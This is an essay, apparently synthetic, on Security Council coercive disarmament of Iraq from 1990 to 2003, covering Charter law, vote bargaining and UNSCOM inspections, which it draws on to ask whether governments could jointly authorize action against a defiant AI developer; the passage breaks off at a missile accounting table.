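# The disarmament of Iraq under Security Council mandates, 1991 to 2003, and what it implies for joint action against a defiant AI developer

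## What the Security Council can authorize, and why the Iraq case is applied to AI

From 1991 to 2003 the United Nations Security Council tried to make Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. The Council set these terms in April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, and backed them with inspections, a trade embargo and, at times, the threat of force. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear programme. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected the chemical, biological and missile programmes until 1999, when the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq without new Council authorization.

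Iraq underwent coercive disarmament, carried out under threat of sanctions or force, rather than negotiated arms control. Most arms control inspectors start by assuming that the inspected state is complying, but UNSCOM's could not. *Iraq*, a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), described their verification regime as the most intrusive yet devised. The record also bears on whether governments would jointly authorize measures against an AI developer that refuses to stop dangerous work.

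### Fifteen members, nine votes, five vetoes

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia (until December 1991 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, the organization's founding treaty, any decision that is not procedural needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against. A permanent member's vote against such a decision is called a veto, and all five have used it, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain, and the draft passes if it still gets nine votes.

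A draft resolution must win nine votes as well as avoid a veto. Even when the five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four of the ten elected members, and any seven members can block a draft by not voting for it.

Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but essentially only when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully. The requirement does not cover votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself. Iraq had no veto and had to hope for help from a permanent member.

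### From a threat to the peace to the use of force

The Council's power to coerce comes from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39 the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat or set a standard of proof, so the determination is a political judgement by the fifteen states then on the Council.

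Once the Security Council has found a threat to the peace, it can order measures short of armed force under Article 41. The article's examples are cutting trade, rail, sea and air links, post and radio, and diplomatic relations, but the Council can order other measures too. Member states have to comply because they agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. An embargo announced by a single government does not bind other states. The target state also cannot object that its laboratories are a domestic matter, because Article 2(7), which generally keeps the UN out of domestic matters, makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII.

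Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces if the Council considers that the milder measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The words "would be" mean that the Council does not have to try sanctions first.

The Charter's drafters expected members to promise the Council troops on call through special agreements under Article 43, but no state has ever concluded one. In practice the Council permits willing states to use their own forces, as it did in November 1990 with the phrase "all necessary means". In the Iraq case, *authorization* therefore means a decision, by a body entitled to make it, that permits states to use measures that would otherwise be unlawful or illegitimate. It does not supply the means, and when it covers force it does not oblige any state to act.

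Invoking Chapter VII is not enough to permit force, because the chapter covers embargoes as well as war. A government that wants to fight under it needs a resolution whose wording permits force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ*, a short guide to the inspections, is therefore too loose when it says that the April 1991 resolution invoked a chapter that "authorizes the use of force to enforce it". Much of the legal dispute in 2003 was over whether the permission given in 1990 could be revived.

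Without Council authorization, states are bound by Article 2(4), which forbids them to use or threaten force against another state's territory or independence. The exception is self-defence under Article 51, which allows a state to defend itself, and others to help it, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures. States must immediately report to the Council what they do in self-defence. Some governments read Article 51 as also allowing a first strike when an attack is imminent, but even on that reading it is hard to justify attacking a weapons programme that may become dangerous in a few years.

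Israel claimed self-defense after its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osiraq research reactor in June 1981, but the Council unanimously condemned the raid. The raid may not have worked very well either. According to *Iraq*, a chronology by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, it reportedly led Iraq to step up its efforts to get nuclear weapons.

### Iraq's weapons before 1991

By 1990 Iraq had chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and had used chemical weapons and missiles in war. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), Iraq later declared that it had made about 3,850 tons of mustard agent and the nerve agents tabun, sarin and VX since 1981, and had used over 101,000 chemical munitions in combat. The Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us* recounts their use against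 Iranian troops and border villages during the war of 1980 to 1988, and against Kurdish rebels and civilians in northern Iraq. The attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja on 16 March 1988 killed an estimated 5,000 people. Iraq had also imported 819 Scud missiles with a range of about 300 kilometres. It rebuilt many of them as the Al Hussein, which carried a smaller warhead twice as far, and fired 189 of these at Tehran and other Iranian cities in early 1988. The biological programme, which was smaller and more secret, produced botulinum toxin and anthrax. Iraq began putting its biological agents into weapons only after invading Kuwait in August 1990. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) records significant progress in the nuclear programme before April 1991 but no indication that Iraq had produced a nuclear weapon. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear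 Weapons Program* estimates that Iraq would probably have had a small nuclear arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

Outsiders knew more about some of these programmes than others. Iraq clearly had chemical weapons and missiles, since it had fired them. But the chemical programme operated as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production, in a country that did need pesticides, and the biological programme took over a working vaccine plant. Iraq built its main biological factory, Al Hakam, in 1988 without foreign contractors. Coalition planners did not know what it was, and it survived the 1991 bombing undamaged. UNMOVIC found that the coalition had targeted only one of the biological programme's five sites.

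### Chronology, August 1990 to March 2003

The main events are listed below. Most dates come from an Arms Control Association publication, the association's sequel *Disarming Saddam*, and UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

| Date | Event | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 1990 | Iraq invades Kuwait; the Council demands withdrawal | 660 |
| 6 August 1990 | The Council imposes a trade embargo on Iraq | 661 |
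| 29 November 1990 | The Council authorizes force if Iraq has not left Kuwait by 15 January | 678 |
| 17 January to 28 February 1991 | The US-led coalition drives Iraq out of Kuwait | |
| 3 April 1991 | The Council sets the ceasefire terms, including disarmament; Iraq accepts on 6 April | 687 |
| May and June 1991 | The IAEA and then UNSCOM begin inspections | |
| 14 April 1995 | The Council approves the oil-for-food programme | 986 |
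| 8 August 1995 | Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defects; Iraq then admits to much that it had hidden | |
| 23 October 1997 | China, France and Russia abstain on a resolution demanding Iraqi cooperation | 1134 |
| 31 October 1998 | Iraq, having suspended inspections in August, stops monitoring as well | |
| 16 to 19 December 1998 | The inspectors leave; the United States and Britain bomb Iraq | |
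| 17 December 1999 | The Council creates UNMOVIC; China, France and Russia abstain | 1284 |
| 8 November 2002 | The Council gives Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply | 1441 |
| 27 November 2002 | Inspections resume | |
| 17 to 18 March 2003 | Inspections end | |
| 19 March 2003 | The United States and Britain attack Iraq | |

### The AI question

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. Suppose a careful developer builds one that is safe, meaning that it does what its overseers intend and nobody can easily use it to cause mass harm. Other developers can still build dangerous systems. The safe system does not make them any harder to build, and may make them easier to build if its methods leak or rivals learn from its success what is possible.

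Perhaps the owners of the safe system could use it for defence, repairing vulnerable software or developing vaccines faster than anyone with a dangerous system could do damage. If this works in every field, nobody has to be stopped and the Iraq comparison loses most of its relevance. But if attack stays easier than defence in even one field, such as engineered disease, someone will want to stop the remaining developers, and some of them may refuse. A defiant AI developer, in this sense, is a company or state project that continues its work after other governments have declared that work unacceptably dangerous and told it to stop.

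Stopping such a developer takes both ability and permission. Ability means knowing where the work is happening and having some way to halt it, by cutting off chips, money or electricity or, at the extreme, by destroying a data centre. A very capable AI system might add considerably to the ability of the government that controls it, but it would not give that government permission, which only other people can grant.

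Council authorization and military force were sometimes combined in Iraq and sometimes largely separate. In January 1991 the coalition had the forces and the Council's authorization to use them. In March 2003 the United States and Britain had the forces but no new authorization. In June 1996 the Council demanded access for its inspectors without threatening force, and Iraq blocked another inspection the next day.

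I think the argument that a government able to stop a dangerous AI developer need not wait for a Security Council vote is weaker than it looks, unless the measure is a quick strike. The obvious example in its favor is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which went ahead without a new resolution.

An embargo works only if other governments enforce it, and inspectors need a government to let them in. A strike is dangerous if the developer is in a nuclear-armed state that regards the attack as an act of war. These constraints do not prove that the Security Council is the right body to ask. A group of allied governments could authorize measures among themselves, and their agreement might carry great political weight, but it would not make the use of force lawful under the Charter.

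The Iraq case is useful for judging whether governments would authorize joint action against an AI developer, but much less so for judging whether they could carry it out. UN inspectors could dig up missile engines and read the serial numbers, whereas a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy. Action against Iraq was in many ways easy to authorize, because Iraq had invaded a neighbour, gassed civilians and lost a war, and it had no veto. Even so, SIPRI observed late in UNSCOM's existence that each crisis had worn down the world's readiness to impose its will on Iraq. There is little reason to expect governments to stay united more easily against a developer that has attacked nobody.

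Four questions help in comparing the Iraqi episodes with one another and with any scheme for AI:

1. Who authorized the measure? The size of the vote matters as well as the result, because a target that sees three permanent members abstain may reasonably hope for more.
2. What evidence did they have? Since Article 39 contains no threshold, the practical test is what the doubtful members will accept, and from whom.
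3. What pressure could they apply? This includes the promise of relief as well as embargoes and bombing, and it depends on whether the target believes either.
4. What rule ended the measure?

The fourth is easy to neglect early in a crisis. The Charter has no general rule for ending sanctions. Unless the Council writes an end date or another way to end them into the resolution, lifting them takes a new decision, with nine votes and no veto, so a single permanent member can keep them in force for as long as it likes. Lawyers call this the reverse veto. The August 1990 embargo on Iraq had no end date.

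## 1990 to 1991: how the mandate was obtained

The Security Council passed twelve resolutions against Iraq between the invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and the end of November. All of them, including the one that authorized war, were about Kuwait. The Council ordered Iraq to disarm only in April 1991, as part of the ceasefire terms. The governments that voted for war were therefore voting to reverse an invasion, and did not first have to agree that Iraq's weapons programs justified a war.

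Five resolutions led from the invasion to the disarmament mandate:

| Resolution | Date | For, against, abstaining | Who held back | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 2 August 1990 | 14, 0, 0 | Yemen absent | Condemned the invasion and demanded withdrawal, but permitted no coercion |
| 661 | 6 August 1990 | 13, 0, 2 | Cuba and Yemen abstained | Imposed a trade embargo |
| 665 | 25 August 1990 | 13, 0, 2 | Cuba and Yemen abstained | Let navies stop and search ships |
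| 678 | 29 November 1990 | 12, 2, 1 | Cuba and Yemen against, China abstained | Let states use force after 15 January 1991 |
| 687 | 3 April 1991 | 12, 1, 2 | Cuba against, Ecuador and Yemen abstained | Set the ceasefire terms, including disarmament |

Cuba and Yemen objected to the coercion, but they did not defend the invasion. According to the list of votes in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, both joined the unanimous votes in August that declared Iraq's annexation of Kuwait void and upheld foreigners' right to leave.

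### From an embargo to a war

Resolution 661 did not specify who could stop ships that ignored the embargo. Alexander Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), a study of why powerful states work through international organizations, describes the argument that followed. American and British warships were already in the Gulf. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wanted to stop ships breaking the embargo at once and complained that another resolution would restrict the allies. James Baker, the US secretary of state, persuaded President George H. W. Bush to wait, arguing that acting without the Council would lose Soviet support and perhaps the vote as well. The Soviets held out for at least ten days, and ships kept passing through the blockade for weeks.

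The United States wanted the new resolution to allow "minimum use of force", which could have meant almost anything. China, France and the Soviet Union insisted on tighter wording. Security Council resolution 665 (1990) let navies use "such measures commensurate to the specific circumstances as may be necessary" to halt ships and check their cargoes. The two wordings are not very different. More important, France and the Soviet Union had argued that the embargo alone did not permit force, and the United States had accepted in practice that it should get a new vote before going further.

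Thatcher opposed going back to the Council for the war too, since other members might amend the text. She could argue that Article 51 of the Charter, on self-defence, already covered a war to free Kuwait, because Iraq had attacked it and Kuwait had asked for help. The French president, François Mitterrand, agreed that Article 51 was legally enough, but told Baker that "fifty-five million French people are not international lawyers" and that he needed a resolution.

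In Resolution 678, the UN Security Council (1990) gave Iraq "one final opportunity" to comply with Resolution 660 and the resolutions that followed it by 15 January 1991. If Iraq did not, states cooperating with Kuwait could "use all necessary means" to carry out those resolutions and to restore peace and security in the area. The text never mentions force, but all the members agreed that the phrase would permit a military strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Gives Iraq Until Jan. 15 to Leave Kuwait or Face War* (1990). The newspaper also reported that this was only the second time since 1945 that UN members had voted to use military force, after Korea.

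"All necessary means" left the choice of weapons, targets and commanders to the states that did the fighting. The Council asked them to keep it regularly informed, but they did not need its further approval. The permission had no end date, and its aim of restoring peace and security in the area was loose. Both features helped the United States and Britain argue in 2003 that the permission had revived.

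When the coalition stopped fighting, Saddam Hussein was still in power. Bush later wrote that the UN resolutions covered driving Iraq out of Kuwait and restoring Kuwait's government, and that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond them. Thompson adds that the costs of an occupation and the fear of a power vacuum also mattered. The coalition did not trust the government it was leaving in place, and it needed some other way to make it less dangerous.

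The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* supplied the mandate. Iraq had to respect its 1963 border with Kuwait and accept a demilitarized zone reaching ten kilometres into Iraq and five into Kuwait. It had to pay compensation from its oil export revenue, honour its foreign debts, help return missing Kuwaitis and stolen property, and renounce terrorism. It also had to accept "unconditionally" the destruction, removal or rendering harmless of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and let inspectors check all this. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it had.

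The formal ceasefire would begin only when Iraq officially accepted these terms. Iraq had reasons to accept besides the fear of more bombing. Coalition troops were still on its territory, and the resolution tied their departure to the arrival of UN observers. The ban on buying Iraqi goods would lapse once the Council had approved the compensation scheme and agreed that Iraq had disarmed, although any permanent member could block that agreement.

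The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Iraq's ambassador, Abdul Amir Anbari, called Resolution 687 "a very bad resolution" that infringed on his country's sovereignty. His government accepted it three days after the vote. The Council could then treat the terms as something Iraq had formally agreed to, but a government that has just lost a war may sign terms it does not intend to keep.

### How the United States won the votes

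*Security Council resolution 678 (1990)* (1990), the UN Digital Library's record of the vote to authorise force, lists in favour four permanent members and eight of the ten elected members: Canada, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Finland, Malaysia, Romania and Zaire. These twelve votes were three more than the required nine. Of the twelve, the United States could count on the Soviet vote least.

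Iraq was an old Soviet ally. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, said until the end of October that force was unacceptable, and he complained to Baker that the Americans wanted him to approve its use against a long-time friend. The military and the political right were pressing him, and the Soviet public had little appetite for foreign interventions after Afghanistan. One Soviet foreign ministry official worried that the Americans would never leave Saudi Arabia.

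On the other hand, the Cold War was ending, the Soviet Union had just lost its hold on Eastern Europe, and it needed help from abroad. According to doc.surf's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 678*, the United States got Saudi Arabia to commit $1 billion in aid to help the Soviets through the winter. Gorbachev also obtained changes to the resolution, so the money doesn't prove that Moscow sold its vote. He wanted milder language and a deadline of 31 January. The Americans wanted an earlier deadline, and France proposed 15 January as a compromise. The Soviets and the French also insisted on a pause for diplomacy, which the final text calls a "pause of goodwill".

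Going through the UN also let Gorbachev support the coalition without seeming to follow the United States. Thompson counted seven references to the UN or the Security Council in the sixteen-sentence joint statement that Gorbachev and Bush issued on 9 September.

China had voted for the embargo and the naval searches, but it abstained on the resolution authorizing war. That let it withhold approval without confronting the United States and most of the Council. If the Soviet Union had also abstained, the resolution would still have passed with eleven votes, but it would have looked much weaker to Iraq.

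Cuba and Yemen voted against. Cuba had been under an American embargo for decades and had no American aid to lose. Yemen, the only Arab state then on the Council, received American aid, which the United States cut after the vote.

Yemen's punishment is the best-known story about buying votes in the Council, but one story cannot show how common the practice is. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the American aid that developing countries received while on the Council with the aid the same countries received in other years, using data from 1946 to 2001. Comparing different countries could mislead, because those that often win seats may also attract a lot of aid for other reasons. The paper also allows for worldwide changes in aid from year to year and for regional trends.

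On average, a seat on the Council raised a country's American aid by 59 percent, or about $16 million for a typical developing country, though this result is statistically rather weak. Kuziemko and Werker found a stronger result when they sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra aid in the quietest years, but their aid rose by nearly 170 percent, or about $45 million, in the busiest.

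The rise in aid is hard to explain by a country's growing importance or its new chance to publicize its needs. Governments start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they cannot arrange to be members during a crisis. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election, rose in the election year, stayed up during its two years on the Council and then fell back. The fight over Kuwait does not account for the whole result, because the increase in busy years is still about 130 percent when 1990 and 1991 are left out, though that estimate is less certain.

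Some of the money seems to have gone through the UN itself. In years when the Security Council was busy, its members' aid from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, which Americans had headed since 1947, rose by about 63 percent.

The study measures what members received, not how they voted, and nobody can observe how Yemen or Zaire would have voted without promises or threats. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* examines voting more directly, using data on Council votes from 1960 to 2015. It argues that the United States rewards friendly countries openly with its own aid, and uses bodies such as the International Monetary Fund to reward countries that American voters like less. This makes payment for votes more plausible, though a government that votes with the United States and receives aid may simply have agreed with it.

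The payments make more sense if the United States wanted a large and varied majority as well as enough votes to pass its resolutions. One measure of voting power, which estimates how often a member's vote decides the result, gives each permanent member 19.6 percent of the power in the Council and each elected member less than 0.2 percent. If the United States only wanted its resolutions to pass, most elected votes would be worth very little to it.

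### Bargaining in the shadow of unilateral action

A permanent member can veto a resolution, but its veto cannot stop another state from going to war. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001), by the political scientist Erik Voeten, models Council bargaining with this in mind. A state's outside option is what it can do alone if the Council refuses to authorize action. When a strong state has a good outside option, it may act despite a veto, and the permanent member that cast the veto then has no influence over the action.

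These invented numbers illustrate Voeten's logic. On a scale of enforcement against the target, 0 is none and 1 is the most severe. The status quo is 0.1. A state with a veto wants 0.2, and the United States wants 1. Each prefers outcomes closer to what it wants.

In the first case, the United States cannot act alone. The veto state's ideal is 0.2 and the status quo is 0.1, so it will reject any resolution above 0.3, which would be further from its ideal than the status quo is. The United States would accept 0.3, because otherwise the outcome stays at 0.1.

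Now suppose that the United States can reach 0.8 by itself but loses 0.1 by acting alone. Because 0.8 is also 0.2 short of its ideal, its total loss is 0.3. A resolution at 0.7 gives it the same loss, so it rejects anything weaker. If the veto state blocks the resolution, the United States acts alone and the outcome is 0.8, so any resolution up to 0.8 is at least as good for the veto state as a veto. Both sides can therefore accept anything between 0.7 and 0.8.

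The veto state still wants 0.2. It votes for 0.7 or abstains only because its veto would no longer preserve the status quo. A Council vote can thus look like agreement when some members have only decided that resisting would be useless.

If the cost of acting alone in this model rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the United States will accept a resolution as weak as 0.4, and the veto state has much more to bargain over. If the cost rises above 0.7, acting alone is worse for the United States than the status quo, so its threat to act alone is empty and the veto state can go back to refusing anything above 0.3.

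In 1990 the United States had most of the troops, but its outside option, attacking without a Council resolution, was worse than its troop numbers suggest. By November Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made Council approval a condition of supporting an attack. An American attack without it might still have succeeded, but the United States would have risked losing the support of the Arab governments whose territory it needed. The model predicts real concessions in such a case, and the United States made some. It accepted a public deadline when it would have preferred more flexibility. It gave the Iraqi army extra weeks to dig in and the antiwar movement at home time to grow, and it limited its aims to Kuwait.

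### What the Council's approval tells other countries

The model takes the disadvantages of acting alone as given. Thompson tries to explain where they come from and why a Council vote reduces them.

Foreign governments know a good deal about military affairs, but they cannot be sure what a powerful state intends. In 1990 Arab rulers feared that the United States wanted to dominate the region, and France worried about losing its own influence there. The United States could easily promise limited aims whatever it intended, but asking the Security Council for a mandate meant accepting delay, bargaining, closer scrutiny and a narrower choice of actions. A government planning to take over the region would have been less willing to accept these burdens, so accepting them made the American promise more believable.

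Most people in foreign countries don't study the details of a distant crisis, and they have little reason to trust the government that wants a war. But they can learn something from the verdict of a body whose members have different interests. Thompson borrows this idea from research that found varied committees in the US Congress give other legislators more credible information than committees of like-minded enthusiasts. By the same reasoning, the approval of the 1990 Council, which included Colombia, Ethiopia, Malaysia and the Soviet Union, was harder to dismiss than the approval of a coalition of America's close friends would have been.

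The results in 1991 fit this account. Almost forty countries sent soldiers or medical staff, and foreign governments contributed $54 billion to the United States. Polls also fit it. About 70 percent of Western Europeans supported military action in 1990, against 19 percent of Europeans in January 2003, but the comparison is not very fair because Iraq had invaded nobody in 2003. A better test comes from January 2003, when pollsters asked about the same war with and without UN authorization. The prospect of authorization raised support by 30 to 50 percent in most EU countries, though the question was hypothetical and some people might have changed their minds if they had disliked the actual resolution.

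The more usual explanation is that Council approval makes a war legitimate, and that people feel a duty to support legitimate actions. Thompson doubts this. He read 325 pages of Council debates from 1990 and found only one place where a speaker approvingly called the Council or its resolutions legitimate. He also points out that in October 1990 75 percent of the French approved of using force, but weeks later only 42 percent approved of France taking part. He argues that more of them would have wanted to join the war if they had felt a duty to support it as legitimate.

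Neither point is decisive. Diplomats can rely on legitimacy without using the word, and people often leave their duties to others. Thompson himself thinks publics probably respond to both information and norms. The distinction may not matter much to a government deciding whether to seek the Council's approval, since approval brings support either way.

Vote-buying is a more serious problem for Thompson's theory. Approval is informative only if members would have refused a bad proposal. If the United States can pay a poor country to vote yes, that vote is little evidence of the proposal's merit, and a public that knew about the payment should discount the vote. This objection applies less to the 1990 votes of France, which was too rich to need American aid, and the Soviet Union, which had strong reasons to refuse even with Saudi money on offer. Foreign publics probably learned more from their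 support than from several extra votes by aid recipients.

### What was unusual about 1990 and 1991

Iraq had openly invaded and annexed a UN member, so nobody needed secret intelligence to establish what it had done. Every government with a stronger neighbour also had some interest in seeing Iraq fail. Disputes about what a country may be building in secret rarely start with an act this clear.

Iraq also had no great power willing to protect it. This was partly luck, since a few years earlier the Soviet Union might well have vetoed an American war against Iraq, its ally. By Thompson's count, the Council passed only seven Chapter VII resolutions during the Cold War but more than two hundred between 1990 and 2004, although most of the later ones concerned peacekeeping.

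Iraq had lost the war before it received the disarmament terms. Coalition forces had routed its army and occupied part of its territory, so the Council could demand far more in April 1991 than it had in November 1990. An undefeated government would probably not have accepted all of Resolution 687.

Other parts of the story depend less on such circumstances. Strong states will still be able to act without the Council, elected members will still need money, and permanent members will sometimes prefer shaping a resolution to having no say over a war. In September 2013 the United States was considering strikes on Syria, which had Russia's protection and had not lost a war to an American coalition. The United States and Russia nonetheless reached an initial agreement on removing Syria's chemical weapons and planned to take it to the Council. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and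 it will happen again* (2013) interprets the agreement as an example of Voeten's logic. But the plan covered only Syria's chemical arsenal, and Russia had helped to write it.

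## 1991 to 1997: how UNSCOM's inspections worked

Iraq made its first declaration on 18 April 1991, within the fifteen days that Resolution 687 allowed. According to the UN chronology of UNSCOM's work, Iraq admitted having some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles and denied having a biological weapons programme. Its nuclear declaration ran to a few paragraphs and covered only activities that the IAEA already knew about. The inspectors stayed until December 1998, much longer than either side had expected. Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that UNSCOM thought the whole job might take as little as 90 days. Kelley adds that the Iraqi government also expected the inspections to end quickly, after which it could return to its banned programmes.

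### From declaration to monitoring

Iraq had to declare its weapons, materials and factories. UNSCOM then checked the declaration and destroyed, removed or disabled whatever Resolution 687 banned. UNSCOM described this procedure in its last full accounting of Iraq's weapons, which the Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors circulated to the UN's members in *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999).

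The procedure put the burden of proof on Iraq. UNSCOM could report that Iraq had failed to comply if Iraq's declaration was incomplete, even without finding a hidden weapon. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled access to the most important information and a mistake would have been likely.

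Resolution 687 did not specify what inspectors could do in Iraq, so UN officials drafted rules and sent them to Baghdad in May 1991. Iraq at first rejected the rules as an infringement of its sovereignty. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996) recounts that Iraq signed on 14 May under heavy Council pressure, including an implicit threat of renewed military action. The rules let inspectors visit any site in Iraq without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could also take documents, photographs and samples, interview people, install cameras and fly over the country.

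The inspectors' first discoveries showed that the April declarations were badly incomplete. In Resolution 707, of 15 August 1991, the Council demanded "full, final and complete" disclosures, immediate access to records and an end to concealment. Iraq then submitted several declarations under that title for each programme. In September 1997 it submitted its fifth on biological weapons, which a panel of international experts unanimously found incomplete.

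Resolution 715, of 11 October 1991, approved detailed plans for long-term monitoring. Destroying the existing weapons would not have been enough, because many of the factories that could make weapons also had lawful uses and Iraq was still allowed to build missiles with ranges up to 150 kilometres. Iraq called the plans unlawful and did not accept them until November 1993. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, thought the UN might have to watch Iraq for another twenty years.

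Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons who had served as an UNSCOM inspector, describes a typical inspection. UNSCOM's staff in New York planned it, and a team of between three and more than fifty people trained in Bahrain before flying to Iraq. For a surprise visit, the team took a roundabout route so that their Iraqi escorts could not guess the target. On arrival they usually ordered the workers to stay, while helicopters watched the perimeter for anyone removing equipment. Surprise was harder to achieve at distant sites, because Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice of helicopter flights so that it could stand down its air defences. UNSCOM reserved a large block of airspace to hide the destination, but the notice still gave Iraq useful clues.

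Monitoring was more routine. The UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes more than 40 cameras at 16 missile facilities, tags on more than 120 pieces of missile equipment and air samplers at chemical plants. Three times a year, UNSCOM selected a tenth of Iraq's permitted missiles, and Iraq had to present them so that inspectors could check whether anyone had modified them to fly further. In 1995 the cameras recorded Iraqi staff making parts on machines that UNSCOM had ordered them to stop using and destroy. Iraq tried to delay but destroyed the machines by the end of July.

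### Borrowed staff, aircraft and intelligence

The IAEA carried out the nuclear inspections through a special Action Team, which reported to the agency's director general and the Security Council. UNSCOM helped choose the sites, recruited experts in nuclear weapon design and supplied vehicles, radios and medics. Tucker thinks this division was a mistake and would have put UNSCOM in charge of everything. He describes turf battles that at times made the two agencies openly hostile to each other. Kelley, who saw the arrangement from the IAEA's side, remembers that friction was common but not debilitating.

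The IAEA could count nuclear material, but it had no experts on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Most of the centrifuge inspectors came from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. They had followed Iraq's purchases for years and arrived with the serial numbers of machines they wanted to find.

UNSCOM borrowed most of its people too, and their own governments paid them. Until August 1991 its teams flew to Iraq in a barely airworthy aircraft leased from the Romanian national airline. Germany then provided transport planes and later helicopters, and the United States lent a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft. UNSCOM chose the U-2's targets and kept its film, which made UNSCOM less dependent on American satellite pictures. The United States showed the satellite pictures to senior inspectors but did not let UNSCOM keep them.

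Governments also had to provide information about Iraq's suppliers. The Washington Institute notes that most were reluctant at first, partly because the information could embarrass them, but came to trust UNSCOM's discretion.

Without foreign intelligence, UNSCOM's inspectors would often not have known where to look, but relying on it made UNSCOM appear less independent. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* records a strong perception that UNSCOM was under the influence of the United States and, to a lesser degree, Britain. Iraq complained that the inspectors were collecting intelligence for hostile purposes, and accusations of espionage later seriously damaged UNSCOM.

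### The standoffs of 1991 to 1993

In June 1991 nuclear inspectors went looking for calutrons, giant electromagnets that can enrich uranium by separating its isotopes by weight. Few photo analysts knew this 1940s technology, and American intelligence could not explain the saucer-shaped objects in its pictures until a human source helped. Iraq trucked the magnets from its main nuclear research centre to a barracks. The inspectors glimpsed them there but could not get into the barracks until the trucks had left. With help from American satellites, UNSCOM traced the trucks to Fallujah, where the inspectors arrived just as the trucks were driving out. When the inspectors gave chase, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

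The Council's president deplored the obstruction in a statement on 28 June, and the Council had a high-level mission sent to Baghdad. A week later Iraq promised immediate access to sites and agreed to let inspectors stop vehicles. Inspectors later obtained the calutron equipment and supervised its destruction.

In September 1991 inspectors carried out two dawn raids to find documents. Americans led the raids and made up about 90 percent of the team. At the first building Iraqi officials took the documents back. The next day the inspectors refused to hand over documents they had found at another building, and Iraqi soldiers held them in the car park there for four days. The Council's president threatened enforcement action by member states, and Iraq let the inspectors leave with the papers. The inspectors had already smuggled out two progress reports on the nuclear weapons programme, which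 Kelley says guided the inspections for years.

In July 1992 UNSCOM had reliable information that the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad held archives on banned weapons. Iraq kept the inspectors out for about three weeks. They got in only after the Council threatened military action, and what they found suggested that someone had removed material in the meantime.

On 6 July the Council's president had called Iraq's refusal a "material and unacceptable breach" of Resolution 687. The United States and Britain understood a material breach to be a violation of the ceasefire terms serious enough to revive the Council's 1990 authorization to use force. A president's statement needs the consent of all fifteen members, but it is not a resolution and does not itself authorize force. Members could therefore agree that Iraq had committed a material breach while disagreeing about its legal effect.

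The distinction became important in January 1993, when Iraq refused to let UNSCOM fly its own aircraft into the country. Iraq also made incursions into the demilitarized zone on the Kuwaiti border and increased its military activity in the no-fly zones, parts of northern and southern Iraq that American, British and French aircraft had closed to Iraqi planes. The Council's president twice warned of "serious consequences". France, Britain and the United States then bombed sites in southern Iraq without a new resolution, and Iraq told UNSCOM that its flights could resume. The bombing probably helped, but Iraq had also provoked the three governments in other ways, so they might not have bombed over inspections alone.

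Iraq resisted again in the summer of 1993, refusing to allow cameras at two missile test stands. This time another warning from the Council was enough to make it give in. Direct confrontations were less frequent over the next few years, which Tucker attributes to Iraq's hope of ending the embargo.

In June 1996 Iraq declared five military bases off limits, and it kept refusing access after the Council demanded it. Ekeus went to Baghdad and agreed on special procedures for "sensitive sites" that took account of Iraq's security concerns. Iraq then said it would open all five bases, but the agreement had added a category of site that the 1991 rules did not contain. In September 1997, inspectors waiting to enter a sensitive site filmed Iraqis moving files, burning documents and dumping cans of ash into a river. One of Kelley's general lessons is that inspectors who give away rights find them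 hard to recover.

### Counting missiles and bacteria's food

UNSCOM's main accounting method was the material balance. Inspectors took the amount Iraq had imported or produced, subtracted what it had used or verifiably destroyed, and classed the remainder as unaccounted for.

The method worked best for the 819 Scud-type missiles that Iraq had imported. UNSCOM's final figures, as Türk and van Walsum circulated them, were:

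| What happened to the missiles | Number | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
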